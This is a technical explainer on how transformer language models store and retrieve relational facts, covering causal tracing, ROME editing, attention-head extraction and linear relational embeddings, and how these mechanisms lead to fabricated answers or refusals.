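# How transformers represent and retrieve relational knowledge, and how this yields fabricated answers

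## What does a language model have to do to answer a question about a fact?

A language model is a computer program that takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Developers train a model on a very large body of text by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions are good. A trained model will continue "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet" even though nobody typed facts into it, so its weights must hold the link between the musician and the instrument in some form.

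Researchers who study relational knowledge usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) gives the examples (Miles Davis, plays the instrument, trumpet) and (Carol Jantsch, plays the instrument, tuba), which share a relation. The notation dates from the 1950s. It separates the relation, which many facts share, from the subject and object, so one can ask how a model handles "plays the instrument" in general. However, a person may have two occupations, and companies replace their chief executives, so a data set that lists one object per subject will mark some correct answers wrong.

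To get from the prompt to "trumpet", a model has to connect the name to whatever its weights store about Miles Davis, pick out his instrument from other facts that may be stored there (such as his birthplace, Alton, Illinois), and turn the result into a word.

### From the prompt to the next word

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017. A transformer handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Suppose "Miles Davis plays the" splits into four tokens, one per word. The model looks up each token in a table called the embedding matrix and gets a list of numbers called the token's embedding. The Llama-type model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), for example, has 4,096 numbers per token and 32 layers.

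The layers rework these lists one after another. Every layer adds something to the list at each of the four positions, and the running total at a position after a given layer is that position's hidden state. (Many papers call the running total the residual stream.) Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write this as a sum, which in slightly simplified form is

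$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_i^{l} + \mathrm{MLP}_i^{l}$$

Here $x_i^{l}$ is the hidden state at position $i$ after layer $l$, and the other two terms are the contributions of the layer's attention heads and MLP. The first hidden state at "Davis" encodes little more than which token is there. By the last layer, according to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a single matrix multiplication converts the hidden state into scores for the next token.

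Attention heads are the only parts that carry information from one position to another. For each position, a head computes positive weights, which add up to one, for that position and the ones before it. It multiplies the weighted sum of the hidden states at those positions by a learned matrix and adds the result to the hidden state it is updating. This lets a head at "Davis" bring in information from "Miles".

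Attention in these models runs only backwards, so the hidden state at "Davis" cannot include anything from "plays" or "the". It is the same whether the sentence continues with "plays the" or "was born in". In a prompt of this form, what the model assembles about Davis at his name therefore cannot depend on the relation. (In "What instrument does Miles Davis play?", "instrument" comes before the name, so the hidden state at the name can depend on it.) Only the last position has access to the whole prompt, and the prediction comes from there. For their experiments, Hernandez and colleagues take the hidden state at the last token of the subject's name, usually from a middle layer, as the subject representation.

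The MLP layer, short for multi-layer perceptron and also called the feedforward block, works on each position separately. Its formula is

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = g(xW_{\mathrm{in}})\,W_{\mathrm{out}}$$

The matrix $W_{\mathrm{in}}$ compares the hidden state with thousands of learned patterns. The nonlinear function $g$ roughly lets strong matches through and damps the others. For every pattern that matches, $W_{\mathrm{out}}$ adds a corresponding vector to the hidden state. This is why researchers often liken MLP layers to a key-value memory, and why they look there first for stored facts. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (Beckmann, 2026) gives an idealised example for the prompt "Michael Jordan plays", in which an MLP layer adds "basketball" at the surname and an attention head carries it to the end of the prompt.

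The model multiplies the last layer's hidden state at the last position by one more matrix, the unembedding matrix, to get a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each one and dividing by the sum of the results, so only differences between logits matter. If "trumpet" has a logit 2 higher than "piano", it is about 7.4 times as probable. The model then outputs one token, either the most probable one or a random draw, appends it to the text and runs again for the next token. An object whose name is several tokens long therefore takes several runs, and experiments often check only its first token, as Hernandez and colleagues do.

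### What a hidden state can hold

A list of 4,096 numbers is a vector. It represents a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions, or an arrow from the origin to that point. Transformers use vectors because their operations are sums and matrix multiplications, and because training works by small adjustments, which requires numbers that can change a little at a time.

A single one of the 4,096 numbers rarely means anything a person could name. A direction, which is a fixed pattern of proportions across all the numbers, is more likely to. A hidden state can extend a long way along a direction or hardly at all. Beckmann compares directions to sliders that layers adjust by adding vectors. One slider might stand for "is a musician" and another for "the text is in French". A space of this size has room for a great many directions that barely interfere with each other, so one hidden state can hold many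 properties at once.

The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, an older technique that gives each word a single fixed vector. Subtracting the vector for "Spain" from the vector for "Madrid" and adding the vector for "France" gives a vector close to the one for "Paris". The difference between the "Madrid" and "Spain" vectors therefore behaves like a direction for "capital of", which is a primitive way to represent a relation.

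This example may not generalize. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note that GloVe, a widely used set of word embeddings, reportedly solved 75% of the analogies in one test but under 30% in a larger one. They also distinguish a strong claim, that every feature a network uses is a direction, from a weak claim that some features are. The strong claim looks false. Some models, for instance, arrange the days of the week in a circle, which fits the way the days repeat. Many examples support the weak claim, but they don't guarantee that any other feature is a direction. Lee and colleagues argue that a statement about a direction has a definite meaning only when it specifies the model, layer, feature and data set.

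### Probes, patching and the Jacobian

Nobody can look at 4,096 numbers and see a trumpet in them, so researchers rely on indirect methods.

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on hidden states. Given many hidden states labeled, for example, as "musician" or "not musician", it searches for a direction that separates the two groups. The researcher then tests it on hidden states that weren't used in training. High accuracy shows that the information is present in the hidden state, but as Ferrando and colleagues stress, this is a correlation and not evidence that the model uses the information.

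Activation patching directly tests whether a model uses the information in a hidden state. The researcher runs the model on one prompt, saves a hidden state (or the output of some model component), substitutes it for the corresponding one during a run on another prompt, and checks how the output changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists causal tracing and interchange intervention among the method's other names. Suppose the hidden state at "Stevens" in "Cat Stevens plays the" replaces the one at "Davis" in "Miles Davis plays the". If the answer changes from "trumpet" to "guitar", that vector carried what the later layers needed. A finer version replaces only one component of the vector. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes swapping the "France" component for "China" inside the company's model Claude while it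 processed questions about capital, language, continent and currency. The answers became Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan, so all four relations drew on the same representation of the subject.

The Jacobian describes how an output vector changes when someone nudges an input vector. Write $F$ for everything the model computes between a subject representation $s$ and the final hidden state $o = F(s)$. The Jacobian $J$ is then the matrix of all the partial derivatives of $F$ at $s$, some 17 million numbers if both vectors have 4,096 entries, and for a small nudge $\Delta$

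$$F(s + \Delta) \approx F(s) + J\Delta$$

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) puts the error of this approximation at about 5% for single transformer layers and small changes to the input. But a Jacobian describes a nonlinear function only locally, as *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) points out, and replacing Miles Davis with Carol Jantsch is not a small change. Only an experiment can show whether a matrix computed for one musician predicts anything about another.

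### Answers, fabrications and refusals

Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, produces a base model, which only continues text. Given the prompt "What instrument does Miles Davis play?", a base model may well answer, but it may also continue with more quiz questions, because the web contains lists of them. Developers turn the base model into an instruction-tuned model by training it further on examples of helpful replies and on people's ratings of its output. This changes the model's weights but not its architecture.

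When such a model gets a question about a fact, its reply can be correct, it can be a fabricated answer, or it can be a refusal. A fabricated answer is a specific answer without knowledge behind it; the research papers call it a hallucination. A refusal tells the user that the answer is unknown and names no value. (Models also refuse requests that are dangerous to fulfil. That is a separate behaviour with its own training data, and *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) treats the two apart.)

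In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked models about invented subjects and counted any specific answer as a fabrication, even a hedged one such as "I am not sure, but his name might be John" or a guess that happened to be right. Gemma-7B-IT refused to name the father of "Emily Brown", replying that it had no information. Mistral Small 3 fabricated a profession for "Busu Bobaka", replying that Busu Bobaka is a YouTuber.

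Replies about invented subjects are easy to sort, and human checkers agreed with the automatic labels on all 200 they checked. Replies about real subjects are harder to sort, and agreement fell to 83%. A reply that differs from the answer key may be fabricated, out of date, or a second valid answer, and a reply that matches the key may be a lucky guess.

A language model has to learn to decline a question. Softmax always spreads a total probability of one over the vocabulary, so some token always ranks highest, even when the model's weights hold nothing relevant. "I don't know" is itself a string of tokens, and its first token has to outscore candidates such as "trumpet", "piano" and "guitar". Pretraining does little to raise that token's score because, as Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains, the model must always supply a guess for the next word.

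Language models learn to refuse questions they can't answer mostly after pretraining. In Lu and colleagues' tests, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B refused 33.5% of the questions about invented subjects, and the instruction-tuned version refused 79.5%. The base model could refuse some questions by imitating people who admit ignorance in ordinary text. The labelling rules also counted off-topic replies as refusals, which probably raised the base model's rate.

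A model's learned habit of declining to answer can depend heavily on the prompt. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers trained a model on questions, half of which came with an instruction to answer "I don't know" if no answer was available. When they left that instruction out of the test prompts, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions dropped to zero. Lu and colleagues also found that prompt wording mattered a good deal. Their main prompt asked for a single short phrase, and when they told the models to answer only if they knew, fabrications almost disappeared in most of the models. A refusal rate therefore depends on both the model and the prompt. A model that has learned to decline may also decline questions it could have answered, which *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) calls over-abstaining.

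Busu Bobaka is an invented person, and no triple in the training data links that name to a profession. A language model still splits the name into tokens, converts them to embeddings, and adds to those embeddings in 32 or more layers, which explains why it outputs some word. It is much less obvious why the word should be a profession, why the model should give it without any sign of doubt, and why it should score higher than the first token of "I don't know" when developers have trained the model to decline.

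## How does a stored fact reach the answer?

Researchers first looked for stored facts in the MLP layers. These hold about two thirds of a typical transformer's weights, but until 2020 most studies of transformers focused on attention.

### MLP layers as memories

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, started by writing the MLP formula as a sum:

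$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i g(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

Each key $k_i$ is a learned pattern in $W_{\mathrm{in}}$, and each value $v_i$ is the vector that $W_{\mathrm{out}}$ adds when that pattern matches. An MLP layer works like a dictionary, except that it returns a blend of all the values whose keys match to some degree instead of a single entry.

The formula holds just as well for an MLP layer with random weights, so it doesn't show that the keys of a trained model respond to anything recognizable. To test this, Geva and colleagues sampled 160 of the 65,536 keys in a trained 16-layer model. They collected the 25 training passages that activated each key most strongly and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key and 3.6 on average. In layers 1 to 9, most patterns were superficial, such as passages that end in the word "substitutes".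 From layer 10 upwards, the patterns had more to do with meaning. One key in layer 10 responded to statements that something is part of a larger group, which is close to what researchers in this field call a relation.

The values were harder to interpret. The researchers multiplied each value by the unembedding matrix to find its top-scoring word. In the upper layers, that word matched the actual next word of the key's strongest passage up to 3.5% of the time. This is far above the chance rate of 0.0004%, but most values still didn't match. A typical passage activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 memories in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top-scoring word was not the top-scoring word of any single memory in it. So if an MLP layer stores Miles Davis's instrument, it probably doesn't do so in a single memory dedicated to him.

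Researchers still use the key-value interpretation. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that the memories are almost as easy to interpret as the output of sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to split hidden states into meaningful parts. But the patterns the students found were correlations, so they didn't show that a model uses these memories when it answers a factual question.

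### Causal tracing and its critics

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, tested this with a form of activation patching that they call causal tracing. It runs the model three times. In the clean run, the model receives "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". In the corrupted run, the researchers add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, so the model can no longer tell which building the prompt is about and "Seattle" loses probability. In the restoration run they keep the noise but put back one hidden state $h$ from the clean run. The indirect effect of that hidden state is the probability it wins back for the right object $o$:

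$$\mathrm{IE}(h) = P_{\text{noise},\,h\text{ restored}}(o) - P_{\text{noise}}(o)$$

Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right object by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one hidden state at the last token of the subject's name, at layer 15, raised it by 8.7 points, and this effect was the new discovery. Hidden states just before the prediction also had large effects, as expected, because the answer has to be there by then.

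When Meng and colleagues restored only the MLP contributions at that token, they recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Restoring hidden states from the lowest layers no longer helped when they held the later MLP layers at their corrupted values, so the benefit of those states depended on the MLP layers above them. They proposed that the middle MLP layers take in a representation of the subject and add what the model has memorized about it, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

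If that is right, it should be possible to change a fact by changing one of those layers. Their editing method, ROME, treats the second weight matrix $W$ of an MLP layer as a memory. (Here a key is the whole pattern of activations that a subject produces inside the layer, not the pattern of a single neuron.) To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME computes the subject's key $k_*$, searches for a vector $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris", and changes the matrix to

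$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

Multiplying out gives $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$, so the layer now returns the new vector for the Space Needle. The matrix $C$ records which keys are common in ordinary text, so that the edit disturbs other subjects only slightly. On a standard set of 10,000 edits, ROME produced the new answer 99.8% of the time.

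Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) showed in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that successful ROME edits are not strong confirmation of causal tracing's results. For 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, completes correctly, they compared the causal tracing result at a layer with the success of a ROME edit at the same layer. At layer 6, the default for editing, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most layers it was about zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. Causal tracing placed many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet editing worked very well at layer 6.

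The likely reason is that an edit doesn't have to remove anything. All layers add to the same running total, so a strong vector for "Paris" from layer 6 can outweigh a vector for "Seattle" from layer 18. Hase and colleagues still consider causal tracing a reasonable way to find which hidden states carry information about the object, but a successful edit is very weak evidence of where the model stored the original fact.

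### Enrichment, transfer and extraction

Causal tracing also does not explain how the model picks one fact from everything it has stored about a subject. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) gives the most influential answer. It studies GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using about 1,200 prompts per model that the model completes correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by" (Apple).

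Only attention moves information between positions, so researchers blocked attention selectively to trace how the answer is retrieved. For a few neighbouring layers at a time, they prevented the last position from reading either the subject's tokens or the remaining tokens, which express the relation. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the relation in earlier layers cut it by 35% to 45%. The last position therefore takes in the relation before the subject, and this held when the researchers varied the order of the two in the prompt.

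From this and further experiments, Geva and colleagues describe recall as three steps.

**Enrichment.** While the model processes the subject's name, the MLP layers add many of the subject's attributes to the hidden state at the name's last token. The researchers multiplied this hidden state by the unembedding matrix, as if it came from the last layer, and looked at the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For Joe Montana, GPT-J's list included "football", "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired". Across many subjects, they measured the share of the 50 tokens that also appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. This share rose from layer to layer, to nearly 50%. In GPT-2 XL, it was 4.1% for the average of the name's token embeddings before any layer had changed them. Switching off ten consecutive early MLP layers at this position reduced the share by about 88%, while switching off attention reduced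 it by less than 30%. Much of the enrichment therefore happens in earlier layers than Meng and colleagues had suggested.

Related words aren't always correct, though. GPT-2 XL's list for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, contains "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok".

**Transfer of the relation.** Attention brings information about the relation to the last position. This information seems to be ready very early, because when the researchers replaced the hidden states of the relation's tokens with versions from the first few layers, it disrupted later steps much less than doing the same to the subject's tokens. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work from 2024 that separated information about the relation from information about the subject at the last position and transplanted it into other prompts.

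**Extraction.** In the upper layers, attention heads at the last position read from the enriched subject representation and add the requested object. For 68.2% of the prompts in GPT-2 XL, there was at least one attention layer whose contribution at the last position had the final answer as its top token. The figure for MLP layers was 31.3%. The heads were not just copying the most prominent attribute, because the answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject representation they were reading from. In 30.2% of these extractions, the weights of some head already linked a token of the subject's name to the answer. Facts therefore don't sit only in MLP layers. (For many relations a single linear map approximates the extraction step well.)

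Geva and colleagues acknowledge that reading hidden states through the unembedding matrix is only an approximation, particularly in early layers. A third of the prompts also showed no extraction by attention. The blocking experiments are better evidence because they change the computation and measure the effect on the answer.

Newer experiments mostly agree with the three steps. *Beyond Importance* (2026) swapped the outputs of model components between pairs of prompts and scored the effect. The first MLP layer scored 0.214 when the prompts differed in both subject and relation, 0.172 when they shared the subject, and only 0.081 when they shared the relation, so this layer mainly contributes information about the relation. The tenth attention layer's score fell from 0.067 to 0.014 when the prompts shared the subject, which is consistent with this layer fetching information about the subject.

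*Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) examined facts that change with the year. In all four models tested, which attention heads read from the subject depended more on the relation than on the date. Removing what the most relation-sensitive heads read from the subject also affected the answer.

But the contributions of attention and MLP layers to recall vary between models. Choe, Cho and colleagues compared GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek models in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025). In the Qwen-based models, attention in the earliest layers contributed more to recall than the MLP layers did.

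### Looking up an athlete's sport

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to explain, down to the individual neurons, how a model recalls which sport an athlete plays. They used Pythia 2.8B, an open research model, and 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football. The task is a good test case because neither "Michael" nor "Jordan" alone determines the sport, so the model has to combine the two tokens before it can look it up.

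They simplified the computation considerably. Attention in the first two layers copies the earlier tokens of the name to the last one. The next five MLP layers turn this combination into a representation from which the sport can be read. One attention head in layer 16 does most of the extraction, both directly and through other heads that reuse its output. The team multiplied this head's weights by the unembedding vectors for the three sports to get a linear classifier. When they replaced everything from layer 16 onwards with this classifier, it still gave the right sport for 98% of the athletes. When they applied it to earlier layers, its accuracy reached about 90% by layer 6. When they also switched off attention in the later layers and removed the text before the name, accuracy was still 85% at layer 6 and up to 94% with more layers.

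The prompt began with an example about golf, which might have cued the model to retrieve sports. Removing the example made little difference to what the classifier could detect at the name. The model retrieves Michael Jordan's sport whenever it processes his name, whether or not a question about the sport follows.

The team could not explain how the five MLP layers do the lookup. No single neuron or layer was responsible, and the simple schemes they tested were wrong or at best partly right. They now think there may be little about the lookup that people could understand. No rule leads from the name "Tim Duncan" to basketball, so a model has to memorize the pair, and nothing in training favors doing this in a way that people can follow.

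Their selection of athletes may include some whose sport the model merely guessed, a problem that affects most of this research. As they point out in a footnote, if the model guessed at random for 1,000 athletes it didn't know, about 333 guesses would be right, and those athletes could be counted as "known". They kept only athletes for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50%, which reduces the problem but can't rule it out.

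### Why "basketball" wins

*Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2023) found that extraction is less like a database query than the three-step account suggests. In that account, the last position holds the relation and the heads return the matching attribute. The paper's method relies on the final logits being, apart from a scaling step, a sum of contributions from every attention head and MLP layer. Multiplying a single head's output by the unembedding matrix therefore shows how much that head raises or lowers each possible answer. A head's output is itself a weighted sum over the positions it reads from, so what it took from the subject can be separated from what it took from the relation.

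They applied this to 106 prompts covering ten relations, again mainly in Pythia 2.8B, and sorted the heads that raise the right answer by where their contribution comes from:

- **Subject heads** take at least ten times as much from the subject's tokens as from the relation's. They add attributes of the subject even if the question is about something else. On the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still adds a good deal to the logit of "basketball".
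- **Relation heads** have the opposite ratio. They raise many objects of the right type, such as a whole range of sports or capital cities, with almost no regard to the subject.
- **Mixed heads** read from both places and add both kinds of contribution.

The MLP layers at the last position behave much like relation heads. They raise the scores of many objects of the right type without favouring the correct one.

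An example with invented logits shows how this produces an answer. Suppose the prompt is "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" and only five continuations are possible. The example omits mixed heads because they would add to both columns.

| Next word | From the subject | From the relation | Total logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| basketball | 3.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 80% |
| NBA | 3.5 | 0 | 3.5 | 7% |
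| football | 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 7% |
| golf | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 4% |
| Chicago | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 2% |

The right answer, "basketball", comes first only when the two columns are added together. The subject's contributions alone would put "NBA" first at 49%, with "basketball" at 30%. The relation's alone would put "football" first at 44%, with "basketball" at 27%. "Basketball" is the only word that gets a large contribution from both, so its total leads by 2.5, which is enough to give it a probability of 80%.

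If the subject's column were all zeros, as it might be for a name that the model has no facts about, the three sports would still share 97% of the probability. The model would name a sport, most likely "football".

Real models show signs of this addition in their lower-ranked answers. For "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", Pythia ranks "France" first, followed by "Belgium", a country unrelated to the tower, and "Paris", which is closely related to the tower but isn't a country. For Stephen Hawking's university, it ranks Cambridge first, followed by Edinburgh, Manchester and Oxford.

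The evidence for the additive account comes from a small, handwritten set of prompts, with objects that are mostly common words, such as the names of sports and countries. Chughtai and colleagues admit that the boundary around mixed heads is fuzzy, and they don't measure how much each mechanism matters. When they gave the relation heads activations from other prompts, performance didn't drop on average. This is what one would expect if these heads ignore the subject. Preliminary results suggest that relation heads ignore the subject less in larger models.

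Pure addition and a pure query are both too simple as accounts of retrieval. Chughtai and colleagues note that the relation can influence subject heads indirectly, by changing how strongly they attend to the subject. The experiments on facts that change with the year found this shift in four models. A head may therefore add "basketball" even when the question is about Jordan's home country, but add more of it when the question is about sport. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) gives theoretical support for the division between subject heads and relation heads. It constructs a transformer with a single attention layer that recalls facts correctly by combining a relation head with a subject head that filters out attributes belonging to other subjects.

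### Learning a fact and learning to retrieve it

The studies so far all selected facts that the model can recall. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) examines facts that a model has learned but fails to produce. Jang, Kim and Lee invented countries and capitals, so that the facts could not have been in any model's earlier training data, and trained two copies of Pythia-410M, a small open model, in two stages.

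In the first stage, one copy trained on 1,000 facts written only as plain statements ("The capital of A is B."). The other trained on the same facts in five forms: the plain statement, a question with its answer, a short dialogue, an instruction, and the label form "Capital of A: B." In the second stage, both copies trained identically on 1,000 new facts, all written as plain statements. Jang and colleagues then tested 300 of the new facts with eight different requests. The percentages below show how often each copy produced the exact capital.

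| Request | First stage: statements only | First stage: five forms |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| I know that the capital of X is | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| The capital city of X is | 88.5% | 88.5% |
| The city that is the capital of X is | 89.5% | 80.1% |
| The capital of X: | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| X capital: | 0.0% | 22.7% |
| X's capital is | 3.9% | 16.5% |

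Both copies had learned the new facts equally well, judging by the first row and by the probabilities they assigned to the right answers. But when a colon replaced "is", the copy that had seen only statements could retrieve almost none of them. Making the second stage four times as long didn't help.

What the other copy had learned helped mostly with requests worded like those in its first-stage training. Accuracy improved much more on "- Capital of X:", which differs from a trained form only by a hyphen, than on the two requests that shared no pair of neighbouring tokens with any trained form. The first-stage facts didn't have to be true, or even about capitals, to help. Accuracy on the hyphenated request was still 63.9% after a first stage in which every capital was wrong, and 90.0% after a first stage about currencies.

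To find the cause, Jang and colleagues ran the statements-only copy on "- Capital of X:" and replaced the hidden state at the last position, just before the answer, with the one from "The capital of X is". Accuracy rose from 0.0% to 96.3%. The reverse replacement lowered accuracy on the plain statement from 99.7% to 2.3%. Replacing the hidden state at the country's name had no effect, so the information the model had assembled about the country was apparently intact.

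The replacement seems to supply a general condition for retrieving facts at this point in the text, which the three-step account doesn't include. A hidden state from a prompt about a different country worked nearly as well (95.1%), which suggests that the replacement doesn't simply contain the answer. A hidden state from a prompt about a currency also worked (94.6%), so the replacement can't be specifying the relation either, or the model would have answered with a currency. Most of the effect came from a single direction, which the researchers computed by comparing prompts that end in "is" with prompts that end in a colon. Adding this direction to the hidden state raised accuracy from 0.0% to 92.1%.

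The same hidden state also matters during training. The researchers shifted it towards the colon form while training the model on the new facts, without changing the text, and then tested the model normally. Accuracy on "The capital of X:" was 94.3%, compared with 2.4% after training without the shift and 10.0% after training with a shift in a random direction.

These are small models that learned artificial facts in a very uniform format. Recall of facts that appear on the web in hundreds of phrasings probably depends much less on how the question is worded. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a somewhat larger model with different pretraining, answered 60.3% of the hyphenated requests without any intervention. Still, a wrong answer to one phrasing is weak evidence that a model lacks the fact. Some apparent fabrications about real subjects may come from models that would have answered correctly if the question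 had ended differently.

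## How can a single linear map stand for a relation?

Researchers represented relations as matrices before transformers existed. *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts using Linear Relational Embedding* (Paccanaro and Hinton, 2000) represents every concept as a vector and every relation as a matrix. Multiplying a person's vector by the matrix for "aunt" should produce a point close to the vector for that person's aunt, and the program returns the concept whose vector is nearest to that point.

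Their simplest test was addition and subtraction on the digits 0 to 9, where counting past 9 starts again at 0. Suppose the ten digits are spaced 36 degrees apart around a circle. Then "add 3" is a rotation by 108 degrees, which a 2×2 matrix can carry out. The rotation moves 4 from 144 degrees to 252 degrees, the position of 7. They trained the vectors and matrices on 70 of the 90 possible problems, and the program learned an equivalent arrangement on its own and solved all 90.

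It is not enough to train the program to bring $Ra$ close to $b$ for every triple $(a, R, b)$, because it could do that by shrinking all the vectors to zero. Paccanaro and Hinton therefore maximized the probability of the right concept $b$ among all the concepts $v$:

$$P(b \mid a, R) = \frac{e^{-\lVert Ra - b\rVert^2}}{\sum_v e^{-\lVert Ra - v\rVert^2}}$$

The method also learned two family trees with 24 people and 12 relations, using three numbers per person. When the researchers left 12 of the 112 triples out of the training data, the method completed all 12. It found both aunts of a person called Colin, although the training data didn't list them as his aunts.

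Some vector is always the nearest, so the program gives an answer even when the right answer is not among the concepts it has learned. Paccanaro and Hinton saw this as a limitation and suggested a threshold distance beyond which the program would answer "don't know". In a first test with sums that exceeded the largest known number, the program learned to place the results beyond the threshold.

### Extracting a matrix from a transformer

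Paccanaro and Hinton trained their vectors so that matrices could represent the relations between them. Language models are not trained this way, and the layers between a subject's name and the answer contain many nonlinear steps. Hernandez and colleagues asked whether, for a given relation, a language model still behaves as if it multiplied the subject representation by one matrix and added one constant vector.

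Take the relation "plays the instrument". As before, $s$ is the subject representation and $F(s)$ is the final hidden state. For one musician with representation $s_0$, the Jacobian $J$ of $F$ gives the approximation

$$F(s) \approx F(s_0) + J(s - s_0) = Js + \big(F(s_0) - Js_0\big)$$

The part in brackets doesn't contain $s$, so the right-hand side is a matrix times $s$ plus a constant. The hypothesis is that this works even for other musicians, whose representations are not close to $s_0$.

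A single musician might give an unrepresentative Jacobian, so Hernandez and colleagues average over eight:

$$W = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} J_i, \qquad b = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\big(F(s_i) - J_i s_i\big)$$

When they compute the Jacobian for one of the eight facts, they put the other seven before it in the prompt, which makes the model more likely to continue with an instrument. The averages are good estimates, assuming the model's deviations from a linear function cancel out across subjects. Using more than about five examples helps little.

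The finished linear relational embedding, or LRE, is

$$\mathrm{LRE}(s) = \beta W s + b$$

The number $\beta$ corrects for $W$ underestimating how much the model's output changes. When Hernandez and colleagues moved from one subject representation to another, the output changed about 2.5 times as much as $W$ predicted for the sports of professional athletes and 4.2 times as much for the capitals of countries. They relate the problem to layer normalization, which rescales hidden states to a standard size, so a matrix can get the direction of a change right but its size wrong. For GPT-J, they set $\beta$ to 2.25 for all relations, which raised the average agreement between the LREs and the model from 43% to 59%.

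### An example in two dimensions

The following numbers are invented. Suppose hidden states have only two entries, and the two entries of the final hidden state are the logits for "trumpet" and "guitar". Two musicians serve as examples:

| | Subject representation $s$ | Model's output $F(s)$ | Jacobian $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles Davis | $(3, 1)$ | $(6, -1)$: trumpet | $\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$ |
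| Cat Stevens | $(0, 4)$ | $(2, 5)$: guitar | $\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$ |

The average of the two Jacobians is

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

To find the constant $b$, we multiply each musician's vector by his own Jacobian and subtract the result from the output. This gives $(6,-1) - (4,-2) = (2,1)$ for Davis and $(2,5) - (-4,4) = (6,1)$ for Stevens, and the average is $b = (4,1)$.

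Jimi Hendrix was not used in the fit. Suppose his representation is $(1,4)$, so $Ws = (1,3)$. With $\beta = 1$, the LRE returns $(1,3) + (4,1) = (5,4)$, which gives "trumpet", the wrong answer. With $\beta = 2$, it returns $(2,6) + (4,1) = (6,7)$, which gives "guitar". The constant $(4,1)$ shifts every output towards "trumpet", so the part that depends on Hendrix has to be large enough to outweigh it. With $\beta = 2$, the LRE still gives the right instruments for Davis, $(10,-3)$, and Stevens, $(4,9)$.

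Like Paccanaro and Hinton's program without a threshold, this LRE returns an instrument for every vector, including one that belongs to no musician.

### Two tests: prediction and editing

Hernandez and colleagues test an LRE in two ways. Faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which the LRE's top token is the same as the full model's. An LRE that reproduced all of a model's mistakes would be perfectly faithful. (In this study the distinction hardly matters, because the researchers kept only facts that the model gets right.)

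The causality score measures whether the LRE can be used to change the model's answer. Suppose the LRE fits both Miles Davis, with representation $s$ and output $o$, and Cat Stevens, with $s'$ and $o'$. Subtracting one equation from the other removes the constant:

$$o' - o = \beta W(s' - s)$$

Solving for the difference between the two musicians gives the edit:

$$\Delta s = \frac{1}{\beta}W^{-1}(o' - o)$$

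In the invented example, with $\beta = 1$, $o' - o$ is $(-4, 6)$ and the edit is $(-4, 2)$. Adding it moves Davis from $(3,1)$ to $(-1,3)$, close to Stevens at $(0,4)$.

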